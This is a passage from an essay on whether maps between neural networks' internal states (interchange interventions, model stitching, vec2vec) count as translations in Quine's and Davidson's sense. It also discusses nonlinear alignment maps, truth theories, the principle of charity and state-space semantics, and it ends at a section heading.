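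To test whether a network follows that algorithm, a researcher swaps internal states, much as Grant did between counting networks. Suppose both equalities hold for one input, so the answer is "true". The researcher takes the part of the state that supposedly stores the first equality and replaces it with the same part from a run in which parts 1 and 2 differ. The algorithm would then output "false", and so should the network. The interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's.

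As with the counting networks, the researcher makes the swap in new coordinates. An alignment map $\phi$ supplies these coordinates, and its inverse $\phi^{-1}$ converts the result back. Researchers had usually restricted $\phi$ to rotations. Sutter and colleagues proved that if $\phi$ can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task aligns perfectly with every network that solves it.

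The proof needs five assumptions. The possible inputs must be countable, as texts and digital images are. No two inputs may produce the same state at any layer. At every layer, each possible answer must have some state that leads to it. The network must have enough neurons, in the right order, to hold the algorithm's variables, with at least one to spare in each layer. The network must also solve the task.

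Because there are more real numbers than inputs, $\phi$ can write into every coordinate a number that identifies the entire input. Any variable of the algorithm can then be looked up from any coordinate. A swap combines coordinates from two different inputs, and no ordinary run produces that combination. So $\phi^{-1}$ can map it to any state not already in use, and the proof uses one that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. In effect, $\phi$ carries out the algorithm and the network only has to output the result.

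This proves that such a map exists, but not that it can be learned. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained invertible neural networks to serve as $\phi$. On the equality task, in a small three-layer network, rotations scored much lower at the third layer, which suggests that the equalities are harder to find there. A nonlinear map scored close to perfect at all three layers. The most complex map also scored over 80% on an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%.

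They then turned to the Pythia language models and a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and "Kristi gave it to" comes next, the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Alignment was perfect on untrained models of every size. For a model with 410 million parameters, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to do the task after about 3,000 steps. Two smaller models never learned the task, but the maps still aligned them, and did so better before training than after it.

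The theorem doesn't cover the untrained models, because they don't solve the task, so these results are a separate finding. The results are hard to explain unless the map supplies the solution. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly produces a different state for every sentence, and the map finds the order of the names in that state.

The maps worked on new sentences that used the same names as the training sentences, so they had not just memorised examples. But when the test sentences used a completely different set of names, the score was low.

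Nonlinear maps also have limits in practice. For another equality-task algorithm, which stores a copy of part 1, accuracy stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. The network seemed to preserve the necessary information, since 1,280,000 inputs produced no two identical states. The nonlinear map reached over 99% on a training set of only 1,000 examples, but with the full 1,280,000 it never passed 55%, even on the examples it had trained on. The map was probably too small for the function it had to learn.

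Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who allow only linear maps assume that networks store their variables linearly, which may be false. If they drop the assumption, they have no principled way to decide how complex a map may be, and with no limit the test can't fail.

### From an algorithm to a second network

For ordinary stitching with an unlimited map, we don't need the theorem, because a simpler argument gives a stronger result. If the sender gives every input its own state, the state determines the input, and the input determines the receiver's state. So the function

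$$T = g_{\le j} \circ (f_{\le i})^{-1},$$

defined on the states that the sender actually produces, reproduces the receiver's state exactly for every input, old or new. It passes direct matching and functional latent alignment. It exists even if neither network has had any training. It works by recovering the input and running the receiver's early layers on it, so the sender has supplied nothing except an encoded copy of the photograph.

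The theorem is relevant to tests that swap part of a state between two networks. A network is itself a procedure with intermediate values, so a small network could take the algorithm's place in the proof if it had fewer neurons per layer than the other network and gave the same answer to every input. Two separately trained classifiers hardly ever agree on every image, so the proof doesn't cover most real pairs. But the untrained language models also violated one of its conditions, and the maps still succeeded. Swaps between two networks would probably succeed too if the maps were free enough, though Sutter and colleagues didn't test this.

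None of these concerns apply to affine maps, which nearly all the stitching experiments used. The case against affine maps rests on the lookup mechanism. The concerns apply more to the nonlinear translator in vec2vec, though Dar's linear maps did about as well.

The assumption that no two inputs share a state is also less secure in practice. Athanasiadis and colleagues found, for a network that relied on coloured pixels, pairs of very different images with almost the same state. The tiny differences between these states might still identify each image, but a map would have to amplify them into large changes in its output, and a map learned from limited examples is unlikely to do that reliably on new ones. So the failure of a learned nonlinear map can be informative even though an unlimited one would succeed. To interpret a learned map's success, a researcher could train a second map of the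 same size directly from the pixels to the receiver's states. If the second map does as well, the sender's training contributed nothing to the first map's success.

### Eight ways to lay a square on itself

Several maps can succeed equally well and still match points differently. Suppose each of two networks places four kinds of photograph at the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1), and we don't know which corner in one space goes with which in the other. There are 24 ways to pair the corners. Eight of them preserve all the distances: four rotations (including the one that moves nothing) and four reflections. The shapes alone can't determine which of the eight is correct. Knowing one matched pair of corners leaves two possibilities, and knowing a second pair, for a neighbouring corner, leaves one.

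Real sets of vectors are much less regular than a square, so exact ties should be rare. But Csiszárik and colleagues found signs that stitches fitted on a task can also have distinct solutions. They took two copies of their ten-layer network, trained stitching layers between them from different random starts, and kept the ones with a relative accuracy of at least 80%. Then they tested weighted averages of pairs of these maps,

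$$M_\lambda = \lambda M_1 + (1 - \lambda) M_2, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The averaged maps worked about as well as the originals at most layers, but not at the first three, even though the original maps had all been good.

The square shows why averaging is a useful test. A quarter turn to the left and a quarter turn to the right both map the square onto itself, but the average of their matrices is zero, which sends every corner to the centre. Averaging does no harm when two maps differ only in a number that doesn't affect the receiver's output. So the good stitches at most layers are probably variants of one solution, while the first three layers seem to allow several. This doesn't prove that the maps at those three layers disagree about which features correspond, because the receiver's later layers are nonlinear and a mixture of two good states can be a bad one.

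### Rabbits and rabbit parts

The philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that translations between human languages have rivals of this kind that no further evidence can rule out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes his best-known example. A translator is with a speaker of a completely unknown language when a rabbit runs past. The speaker says "Gavagai", and the translator writes down "rabbit". She then asks "Gavagai?" in other situations and notes whether the speaker agrees. Quine thought such reactions were all the evidence there could be.

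A second translator writes "undetached rabbit part", which fits just as well, because wherever there is a rabbit there is also a part of one. We might point to the ear and then the foot and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the words we translate as "is the same as" might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so a "yes" would fit both translations. We can always make up for a change in how we translate one word by changing how we translate others.

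The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that all theories go beyond their evidence, and nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about trees. Quine replied that once we settle on a theory of nature, it fixes the facts about trees but still leaves rival translations open. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. This conclusion depends on his premise that only observable behaviour could make a translation correct, and critics have pointed out that the conclusion would also leave speakers with no definite knowledge of what they themselves mean.

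The square is not an example of Quine's thesis, because there we only lack evidence, which two matched pairs supply. Direct matching on every possible input is not an example either, because each sender state then has exactly one correct target, the receiver's state for the same input.

But the matched inputs give us only what Quine's translators already had. He calls two sentences stimulus synonymous if the same stimulations prompt people to agree to both. Direct matching pairs two vectors because the same photograph produces both, which is nearly the same relation. Even a perfect match doesn't settle whether either vector stands for rabbits or for rabbit parts. Whichever reading we adopt for one network, we can use the map to apply it to the other.

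Davidson gives another example. We could take "Rome" to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence built from the two would keep its truth value, because the two changes cancel. Reordering a layer's neurons along with their outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged for the same reason. Davidson considered this kind of indeterminacy as harmless as the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius. The conversion between those scales, $F = 1.8C + 32$, is an affine map. Researchers who treat two representations as equivalent when an affine map connects them take much the same view, that the networks represent the same thing in different units.

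The theorem about algorithms makes it doubtful that networks escape Quine's problem just because we can look inside them as well as observe their behaviour. A researcher who can read every state and swap any part of it will still find that rival algorithms fit equally well, until someone restricts $\phi$. Sutter and colleagues also cite work by Maxime Méloux and colleagues in which several different algorithms fitted the same network. Looking inside helps to choose between translations only if there is also a reason to prefer some maps to others.

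### Is simplicity more than a convention?

The usual reason is that the map should be simple, and there is a good argument that this is more than a matter of taste. In a plain chain of layers, the layer after the stitch begins by multiplying its input by weights $W$ and adding constants $c$. If the stitching layer is $Mx + s$, the result is

$$W(Mx + s) + c = (WM)x + (Ws + c),$$

which is what the receiver would compute with different weights and constants in that one layer. An affine stitch therefore adds no new step of computation. It tests whether the sender's state is in a form that the receiver's next layer could use directly. A nonlinear map can add a step that neither network performs, like the comparison of $a$ and $b$.

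The results on Pythia support this. The linear maps' scores rose roughly in line with the model's own performance and were nearly perfect only at the end of training, whereas the eight-layer map scored about the same throughout. So the linear scores at least depended on something that training had changed.

However, the argument about the next layer doesn't explain why the limit should be one layer. A network has many layers, and two or three of them could easily work out whether $a$ equals $b$. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some information, including the grammatical structure of sentences, is stored nonlinearly. If a sender stores a concept that way, an affine map may miss it. Linear maps can also contribute to the result themselves, since they sometimes scored higher than the model's accuracy on the task.

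Researchers had already had this argument about probes, small classifiers that read a property off a network's states. They suggested controlling for how much a probe can memorise, or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on a solution. Sutter and colleagues say that their results incline them towards linear storage, but that they can't justify this formally, and they recommend deciding case by case. Quine's translator likewise prefers "rabbit" to "undetached rabbit part" because it makes conversation easier, but Quine denied that this makes it the correct translation.

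Whether there is a principled reason to allow only affine maps seems to depend on what we want to find out. If we want to know whether the receiver could use the sender's representations more or less as they are, the limit follows from how networks compute. If we want to know whether the two networks share a concept, the limit is a convention, because nobody has shown that an affine map must be able to translate a shared concept. The convention can still be useful. If trained senders pass the test and untrained senders fail it on the same inputs and under the same limit, the test has detected a difference that training made.

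## What does Davidson require of a translation?

If the limit on a map is only a convention, we need some other account of what makes a match a translation. Davidson asked what someone would have to know to understand any sentence of a language, and how she could find it out without a dictionary or an interpreter. His answer was a theory of truth for the language and a way to confirm it by observing its speakers.

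### A truth theory for a scrap of German

People learn a limited number of words and rules, but they understand sentences that nobody has used before. In *Truth and Meaning*, Davidson (1967) wanted a theory of meaning to explain how they do it. He argued that giving each word an object as its meaning doesn't help explain this. Take the endless series "the father of Annette", "the father of the father of Annette", and so on. Two rules fix what every phrase refers to. "Annette" refers to Annette, and putting "the father of" before a phrase gives a new phrase that refers to that person's father. Neither rule mentions an object that "the father of" stands for. Such objects don't help with whole sentences either. Someone who asks what "Theaetetus flies" means isn't helped by being told that the meaning of "flies", applied to the meaning of "Theaetetus", yields the meaning of "Theaetetus flies".

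Davidson's alternative was to give the conditions under which each sentence is true. He borrowed the form from the logician Alfred Tarski, whose test for a definition of truth, Convention T, requires it to entail a sentence of this kind for every sentence of the language:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

This is called a T-sentence. It looks trivial only to readers who know German. Six clauses are enough to prove it, along with the T-sentences for a small part of the language:

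1. "Schnee" refers to snow.
2. "Gras" refers to grass.
3. "ist weiss" is true of something if and only if it is white.
4. "ist grün" is true of something if and only if it is green.
5. A name followed by a predicate is a true sentence if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
6. Two sentences joined by "und" form a true sentence if and only if both are true.

By clause 5, "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if "ist weiss" is true of what "Schnee" refers to. By clause 1, "Schnee" refers to snow. By clause 3, "ist weiss" is true of snow if and only if snow is white.

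The first five clauses cover only four sentences. But clause 6 applies to its own results, so a speaker can keep adding "und" and another sentence indefinitely. There are 4¹¹, or about 4.2 million, sentences with exactly ten uses of "und", and the same six clauses give the truth conditions of each.

A whole language is much harder. In the same paper Davidson admitted that he had no account of adverbs, of sentences about belief, or of questions and commands, which don't seem to be true or false.

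### A true theory that gets the meanings wrong

Tarski took translation for granted. He required the right-hand side of a T-sentence to translate the sentence on the left, and he used this to define truth for that language. Goldberg (2012), in *Davidson, Dualism, and Truth*, points out that Davidson reversed the order. He assumed that we understand truth and used it to find the translation, so he couldn't reject a T-sentence for translating badly. Davidson saw the problem and gave the example "'Snow is white' is true if and only if grass is green." Both halves are true, so the T-sentence is true, but it doesn't give the meaning of "Snow is white".

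Davidson answered that we shouldn't judge a T-sentence by itself. It has to follow from a theory that also gets every other sentence right, using the same clause for a word wherever it appears. To see how far this requirement gets us with the German example, suppose a rival theory has "Schnee" refer to grass and "Gras" to snow, and makes "ist weiss" true of green things and "ist grün" true of white things.

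| Sentence | True, on the rival theory, if and only if | Result on both theories |
|---|---|---|
| Schnee ist weiss | grass is green | true |
| Gras ist grün | snow is white | true |
| Schnee ist grün | grass is white | false |
| Gras ist weiss | snow is green | false |

The rival theory is correct for all four sentences, and therefore for every sentence we can build from them with "und". It fails when we add "Das ist" ("That is"). On the correct theory, "Das ist Schnee" is true for a speaker at a given time if and only if the thing the speaker is then pointing to is snow. On the rival theory, the thing must be grass, so every German speaker who points at snow and says "Das ist Schnee" would be mistaken.

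Davidson therefore made truth relative to a speaker and a time. He thought that sentences with words like "that" are a very sensitive test of a theory, because they link language most directly to the everyday objects people care about. A more elaborate rival theory could also reinterpret "Das ist", but he considered that kind of indeterminacy harmless. He even accepted that a theory containing the snow-and-grass sentence would lack nothing essential to meaning if it matched truths with truths throughout the language.

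### Why a translation manual is not enough

A translation manual pairs the sentences of one language with those of another. A manual written in English might pair the Finnish "Lumi on valkoista" with the Basque "Elurra zuria da". An English reader who knows neither language can memorize the whole manual and be certain that every pairing is correct, without knowing that either sentence is about snow. In *Radical Interpretation* (1973), Davidson used this point to distinguish translation from interpretation, which is knowing what the speaker's words mean.

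The difference between knowing that two sentences match and knowing what they mean is easy to miss when one of the languages is our own. We can learn what "Schnee ist weiss" means from a manual that pairs it with "Snow is white" only because we already understand the English sentence. If the manual's instructions were in French, a reader who knew only French would learn that the two sentences match, but not that they are about snow.

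A T-sentence differs because it mentions the German sentence, in quotation marks, but uses the English one. The words "snow is white" on its right-hand side describe how things have to be, so anyone who understands the T-sentence knows what would make the German sentence true. She has to understand the language in which the theory is written, but she doesn't need to know separately what a quoted sentence means.

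### Interpretation from scratch

To show how we could arrive at such a theory without a dictionary, Davidson imagined an interpreter who starts without knowing what a speaker's words mean or the details of what the speaker believes. Her evidence must not assume the meanings she is trying to find. According to Gross's *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, it consists of which sentences the speaker holds true, or prefers true, and in what circumstances. The interpreter can have this evidence before she understands a word because, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas explain in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, she may know that a speaker holds a sentence true without knowing which truth it is. For example, if an honest witness signs a statement in Finnish, we know that she holds it true even if we can't read it.

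People hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe. Davidson's 1974 example was a man who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Both are two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. The man may have mistaken the ketch for a yawl, or he may use the word "yawl" for what we call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, we will probably decide that he uses the word differently. We can do this because we already know the rest of his language and most of what he believes. An interpreter starting from scratch knows neither. Her task is like solving $x + y = 10$ when both $x$, what the speaker means, and $y$, what the speaker believes, are unknown.

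The principle of charity lets the interpreter work out meaning by making an assumption about belief. She assumes that the speaker is right about most things and gives each sentence truth conditions that she thinks hold when the speaker accepts it. For example, she might proceed as follows if she spent a winter with Lena, who speaks only German.

The interpreter starts with sentences that Lena accepts at some times and rejects at others. Lena accepts "Es regnet" whenever it is raining and almost never otherwise, so the interpreter supposes that the sentence is true if and only if it is raining near the speaker. Lena also accepted it once when a neighbour's sprinkler was hitting the window. The interpreter treats this as an understandable mistake, because giving the sentence a meaning that covers sprinklers would complicate the theory just to make one belief true.

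Next the interpreter looks for structure. Lena accepts two sentences joined by "und" exactly when she accepts both, so "und" probably means "and". Davidson thought it hard to imagine a theory of meaning that didn't attribute some logic to the language. The word "Schnee" appears in "Das ist Schnee", which Lena accepts when someone points at snow, and in "Schnee ist weiss", which she accepts all year round. The interpreter can learn little from a sentence that Lena always accepts alone, so the interpreter has to work out the clause for "Schnee" from sentences that Lena accepts only in some surroundings, and can then use it in the others.

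The clauses now yield T-sentences for German sentences the interpreter has never heard. She tests these on Lena and revises the clauses where Lena's answers don't fit. After the revisions, some sentences that Lena holds true will still come out false. Davidson called this remainder the margin for error and noted that the error may be the interpreter's.

Davidson held that interpretation requires charity. Until an interpreter has matched many of the speaker's sentences with her own, she has no grounds for calling any of them a mistake. If someone says that whales are fish, we can disagree with him only if he also believes that whales are large, live in the sea and come up to breathe. If he believed none of that, we would have no reason to think he was talking about whales.

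This is a good argument that interpretation needs a great deal of agreement, but not that more agreement is always better. Suppose a speaker looks at a straight stick half under water and calls it "krumm". The interpreter put the stick there and knows it is straight. If she only wanted to maximize agreement, she would translate the word as "straight". Goldberg attributes a better version of the principle to Davidson's later work, which applies it to sentences that vary with the speaker's surroundings. In those cases we should assume the speaker believes roughly what we would believe in his place. In his place the stick would look bent to us, and "krumm" does mean "bent".

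*Meaning, Truth and Interpretation* separates Davidson's proposal that a truth theory can serve as a theory of meaning from his attempt to confirm such a theory using only behaviour that the interpreter describes in neutral terms. It argues that an interpreter with so little evidence can't reach her goal. This criticism doesn't count against the truth theory as an account of what an interpreter has to know, even if she could never learn it in the way Davidson describes.

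### Why a complete failure of translation makes no sense

Davidson asked whether there could be a language of which we could translate no significant part. He was tempted to reply simply that any evidence that we can't interpret what some creatures are doing is also evidence that they aren't speaking. He thought this was true, but that asserting it without argument would just define a language as something we can translate.

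An opponent might try to reach an untranslatable language by small steps. Perhaps we can translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians can translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but we can't translate Plutonian into English. Davidson asked how we would know that the Saturnians were translating Plutonian. We might take them to be telling us so, but then we should wonder whether we had understood their Saturnian.

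The opponent therefore needs a way to recognize a language that doesn't depend on translating it. The usual suggestion is that a language is whatever stands in the right relation to something outside all languages, such as nature or the stream of experience. This is the scheme–content dualism, which separates a system of concepts from uninterpreted material. Davidson called it the third dogma of empiricism. Quine had already attacked the first two, which were the sharp division between truths of meaning and truths of fact, and the idea that each sentence has its own separate share of experience. Davidson found that descriptions of the relation between scheme and content fall into two groups, those in which the scheme organizes the content and those in which it fits the content.

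To organize a closet is to arrange the things in it, such as shoes and shirts. We would be baffled if someone asked us to organize the closet but not its contents. Similarly, a language can organize nature only if nature already consists of separate things, and a language that sorts those things must have many of the concepts we use to tell them apart. One language may still have a single word for something that another can't express at all, but we can identify such a gap only because both languages talk about the same objects. Likewise, if experience consists of events like losing a button or stubbing a toe, a language that organizes it will be very similar to ours.

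Fitting seems more promising because whole sentences, not just single words, can fit the evidence or fail to. A theory has to fit all possible evidence, since a false theory can fit what we have seen so far. But Davidson argued that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true one. An alien scheme would then be "largely true but not translatable". Convention T, our best account of truth in a particular language, uses a translation of each sentence to state when that sentence is true. Davidson concluded that we don't understand truth independently of translation, so we can't use truth to pick out a language that can't be translated.

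Davidson argued that if we can't make sense of conceptual schemes that differ, we can't make sense of the claim that they are all the same, so he didn't conclude that everyone shares a single scheme.

Goldberg mentions the objection that a scheme might relate to its content in some way other than organizing or fitting it. But he thinks Davidson can do without the argument this objection targets, because Davidson's separate argument against partial failure of translation would, if it works, rule out complete failure too.

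Davidson's use of truth raises another problem. His interpreter needs some grasp of truth before she can translate anything, because she starts by recognizing that the speaker holds certain sentences true. An opponent could ask why that grasp isn't enough to suppose that many of an alien's sentences are true, even though we can translate none of them. Davidson could reply that knowing that someone accepts a sentence doesn't tell us what would make it true, so we could never have grounds for the supposition. This seems correct, but it shows only that we couldn't detect an untranslatable language. To show that there couldn't be one, he needs the further premise that a speaker's meaning includes nothing that a well-placed interpreter couldn't discover. Goldberg quotes later writings in which Davidson states this premise explicitly. Anyone who thinks that a speaker's meaning can include something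 others couldn't discover need not accept the conclusion.

### Has Davidson attacked the right target?

Wang (2009), in *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, argues that Davidson refuted only a notion of conceptual scheme that comes from Quine. On that notion, a scheme is a language together with the sentences its speakers hold true, and two schemes differ when speakers of one reject many sentences that speakers of the other accept. Wang thinks a scheme is instead whatever shapes our beliefs, such as the basic categories of a theory, and so is neither a set of beliefs nor a natural language. English speakers don't all share a belief system, and nobody seriously supposes that all Chinese speakers share a scheme.

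Wang's main example of a difference between schemes comes from medicine. A traditional Chinese physician says that an excess of yin in the spleen makes it painful. According to Wang, a Western physician would have no idea how to assess this claim, and the question of whether it was true or false wouldn't arise for her. He calls this a truth-value gap and finds others in a modern reader's difficulties with Aristotle and the Renaissance doctor Paracelsus. If the core sentences of one scheme are neither true nor false from the standpoint of another, the two schemes share no truths at that level for charity to match. An alien scheme would also not be "largely true" for the interpreter, so Davidson's argument about fitting wouldn't apply to it.

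Wang also defends a milder form of the dualism Davidson attacked. He agrees that no experience is free of all concepts, but he thinks schemes can work on ordinary experience, which we already understand in terms of lasting objects, space, time and ourselves. To enjoy a flower on the table, for example, someone needs the idea that it is the same flower that arrived yesterday. Wang calls these basic experiential concepts and says we can safely assume, from evolution, that all human cultures share some of them. More advanced schemes build on this common ground in different ways.

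Davidson's best reply starts from this common ground. If all human beings think in terms of lasting objects and places, an interpreter can translate a great deal of any human language, and the failures will be local. Davidson said we can make sense of local failures, because the successful translation around them shows us where the gap is. The medical example supports him. Wang states the Chinese physician's claim in English, and only "yin" puzzles us, since we already know what spleens, pain and causes are.

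A truth-value gap doesn't prevent a theory of truth from covering the sentence either. Davidson argued that we can accept that "Bardot is good" is true if and only if Bardot is good, even if the sentence is neither true nor false because nobody can verify it. The theory has to show how "good" contributes to the sentences that contain it, but it doesn't have to explain what goodness is. An interpreter who can't assess claims about yin could likewise take the word into her own language and write a clause for it. But if she doesn't understand the word, she has only a pairing like those in a translation manual. To understand it, she would have to learn how Chinese physicians use it, as their students do. Since students do learn it, the gap doesn't seem to be permanent.

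So Wang hasn't produced a case of complete failure of translation, and his account of shared concepts makes one unlikely among human beings. But Davidson measures differences by comparing which sentences the two sides accept and reject, and Wang shows that this can miss some. Wang also bases the shared concepts on human evolution, so they might not extend to a speaker with a different history. For such a speaker, Davidson would have to fall back on his argument about truth.

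### Five conditions

Davidson never drew up a list of requirements, but the three papers imply five.

1. *Sentences held true.* A translation matches things that the speakers accept as true. A conversion table for shoe sizes is a perfectly reliable match between two systems, but nobody believes a shoe size.
2. *Truth conditions.* The match must give the conditions under which each sentence is true. The manual that pairs Finnish with Basque leaves them out.
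3. *Compositionality.* The truth conditions of each sentence must follow from a finite stock of clauses for its parts. A tourist's phrasebook may give the correct meaning of three hundred sentences, but it is no help with the next one.
4. *Holism.* A word's meaning depends on its role in all the sentences that contain it, so we can't confirm one match in isolation. The rival theory of German was right about four sentences and every combination of them, but had "Schnee" referring to grass.
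5. *Charity in a shared world.* The interpreter must take the speaker to be right about most things, and must be able to observe the circumstances in which the speaker accepts each sentence. If she had only a list of everything that Lena holds true, with no record of where or when, she would know that Lena accepts "Es regnet" but could not connect it with rain.

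## Does a successful map between networks meet Davidson's requirements?

Nobody seems to have applied Davidson's conditions directly to a stitching layer or a translation map. The nearest work, *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026), redescribes the philosophy in the vocabulary of networks. It treats Quine's indeterminacy as a case where the same observations allow different internal states, and Kuhn's incommensurability as a case where a map between two subjects' states works only partially. This assumes that a map between internal states is a kind of translation, which is the point in question. Settling it requires combining Davidson's papers with the stitching experiments and with philosophers' arguments about related questions.

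The strongest candidate for a translation is vec2vec followed by inversion because, unlike stitching image networks, it produces sentences. One embedding model encodes an English email as a vector, vec2vec maps that vector into a second model's space, and an inversion program turns the result back into English that we can read.

### Sentences held true

The people who wrote those emails presumably believed most of what they wrote, so a defender of the maps can claim that a sentence someone held true went in and something like it came out.

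A belief expressed in a text belongs to the writer, not to the embedding model that encodes the text. Davidson's interpreter has to know which sentences the speaker accepts. She can't learn this from an embedding model, because it assigns vectors to "The trade went through", "The trade fell through" and "Did the trade go through?" without accepting or rejecting any of them.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes a system's active concepts from its propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. We can know which concepts are active in a system without knowing its attitudes. If the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even if we knew which, we wouldn't know whether the system believed it, wanted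 it or was only supposing it. A map could therefore match every concept in two networks without showing which propositions they represent or what attitudes they take to them.

An image classifier comes closer to holding something true. When it gives "cat" a probability of 0.95, we might count it as accepting "This is a cat". A classifier trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 would then have a very small language of ten sentences, all about the input image. Researchers also gave both networks the same list of labels, so we don't need a stitching layer to find out that the sender's "cat" matches the receiver's "cat".

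### Truth conditions

A map alone pairs vectors without giving truth conditions, like the manual that pairs Finnish with Basque. The defender's best answer is that inversion supplies the truth conditions by turning vectors back into text. Someone with a Finnish–Basque manual and a Basque–English dictionary can read Finnish if she understands English. Likewise, the recovered email is in English, so its reader knows what would make it true.

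This is a good answer, but it relies more on the dictionary than on the map. Inversion is possible only because someone can run English text through the second model and see which vectors it produces. The map takes the interpretation that English speakers had already given the second model and extends it to the first.

It also extends that reading imprecisely. Jha and colleagues obtained the reconstruction "future transactions may await John G". If the original email had told John that his trade had settled, this reconstruction would reveal his name and the topic, but it would be true in different circumstances. Better inversion programs could make reconstructions more accurate, but at present the whole procedure recovers a text's subject more reliably than its truth conditions.

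### Compositionality

Unlike a phrasebook, a translation map applies to any input, even though it has a fixed number of adjustable values. For example, vec2vec found the right counterparts for passages it had never seen. The contrast with a phrasebook is stronger still for affine maps, provided that networks build their states out of parts.

There is some evidence that they do. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues, who recovered facts such as "Greg lives in Italy" from a language model's internal states piece by piece. One probe found the names, another found the countries, and a third found which name went with which country. The third probe worked because the vectors for a name and its country have the same values in one part of the space.

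Suppose that two networks do something simpler and represent each such sentence as a vector for the person plus a vector for the country. Then

$$v(\text{Greg, Peru}) = v(\text{Greg, Italy}) + v(\text{Ana, Peru}) - v(\text{Ana, Italy}).$$

An affine map preserves equations like this one, in which the coefficients on the right add up to 1. If $T$ sends the three sentences on the right to their counterparts, it must also send "Greg lives in Peru" to its counterpart, even though that sentence wasn't used to fit the map. With 100 names and 100 countries, 199 well-chosen sentences would determine where $T$ sends the other 9,801. This closely resembles Davidson's requirement that a finite set of clauses interpret an unlimited number of sentences.

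A network can't combine words only by adding their vectors, because "Greg taught Ana" and "Ana taught Greg" would then have the same vector. It has to record who did what in some other way, and a map has to preserve that as well. Nonlinear maps aren't guaranteed to preserve even simple sums. Those that Sutter and colleagues fitted scored poorly on new names, whereas a translator who had learned "gave it to" could handle names she had never met.

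A direct test would fit a map between two networks on some combinations of people and countries and try it on the rest. Without such a test, we can say only that an affine map could meet the condition if both networks compose their states in the right way. Even then, the map would only pair composed states with composed states, whereas Davidson's clauses also have to give the conditions under which each sentence is true.

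### Holism and the shape of a space

The philosopher Paul Churchland's account of meaning, state-space semantics, suits translation maps much better than Davidson's does. On this account, a concept is a position in the space of a network's activity, and its content depends on where it lies relative to the network's other concepts. The account is holistic, like Davidson's, but it needs some way to compare positions in two networks that may have different numbers of neurons.

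Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, offered one, and published a fuller version in 2000. The researcher runs the same inputs through both networks. In each network separately, she computes the distance between the states for every pair of inputs, so that 100 inputs give 4,950 distances. She then correlates the two lists. If $d_k$ and $e_k$ are the distances for the $k$-th pair in the two networks, and $\bar d$ and $\bar e$ are the averages, the score is

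$$r = \frac{\sum_k (d_k - \bar d)(e_k - \bar e)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (d_k - \bar d)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_k (e_k - \bar e)^2}}.$$

Here is a small case with three colours.

| Colour | Network with two hidden neurons | Network with three hidden neurons |
|---|---|---|
| red | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| orange | (3, 0) | (3, 6, 6) |
| blue | (3, 4) | (11, 10, −2) |

In the first network, red is 3 units from orange, orange is 4 from blue, and red is 5 from blue. In the second, the same distances are 9, 12 and 15. Each is three times as large, so the correlation between the two sets of distances is exactly 1. If orange and blue had swapped positions in the second network, its distances would have been 15, 12 and 9, and the correlation would have been −1. The method uses only distances within each network, so it doesn't have to match their neurons.

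Laakso and Cottrell trained networks on a single categorization task and found that their hidden layers arranged the inputs similarly, even when the networks had different numbers of hidden neurons or received the inputs in different encodings. Churchland used their technique to defend his semantics, on which two networks share concepts if they arrange them in the same pattern, however differently the networks are wired. On this view, a map that lines up the two patterns pairs each concept with one that has the same content. A good Procrustes rotation would therefore be a translation, and vec2vec probably would be too, because its training penalizes changes in the similarities between texts.

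Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that two state spaces can have the same shape but mean different things, and that people with different histories associate such different beliefs with the same concept that its position in their state spaces would rarely match. *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge* argues that Laakso and Cottrell's simulations can't answer the second objection. One likely reason is that their networks all learned the same task, so their histories hardly differed.

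The point about shape is also hard to avoid. The three distances in the table could belong to three musical notes or three towns. Laakso and Cottrell's method partly answers this by giving both networks the same inputs, so that it compares red with red. But the networks may still respond to different features of those inputs. If background colour and digit always agree in the images, a colour classifier and a digit classifier would both put the red 0s close together and the green 1s somewhere else. Their distances would probably correlate well, though one network sorts by colour and the other by digit.

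Neuroscientists face a similar problem with representational similarity analysis, which compares brains with networks by correlating tables of this kind. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that wrong inferences about mechanism could explain why the method has produced contradictory findings about primate vision.

A defender could also require the pattern to match the structure of the things it represents. Townsend (2023), who extended Laakso and Cottrell's method to a wide range of new networks, works with such accounts. This requirement would rule out the musical notes if the similarities among red, orange and blue differ from those among the notes. But when two domains have the same structure, as colour and digit do on those images, the requirement doesn't determine which one the pattern represents.

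In Davidson's holism, a word gets its meaning from its role in sentences that support or contradict one another, and the distance between representations doesn't measure either relation. "Snow is white" and "Snow is not white" share most of their words, so a model may well place them close together, though no sensible speaker holds both true.

Even within a single network, the connections between facts may be patchier than a speaker's. Chalmers describes experiments in which researchers edited the language model GPT-J so that its outputs placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model then generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower, but it didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". GPT-J is old and fairly small, and newer models may do better. But if neither of two networks connects its facts as a believer would, even a perfect match between their states can't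 supply the connections.

A good map can satisfy a version of holism in which similarity replaces logical relations, and that version is enough for Churchland but not for Davidson.

### Charity that nobody can refuse

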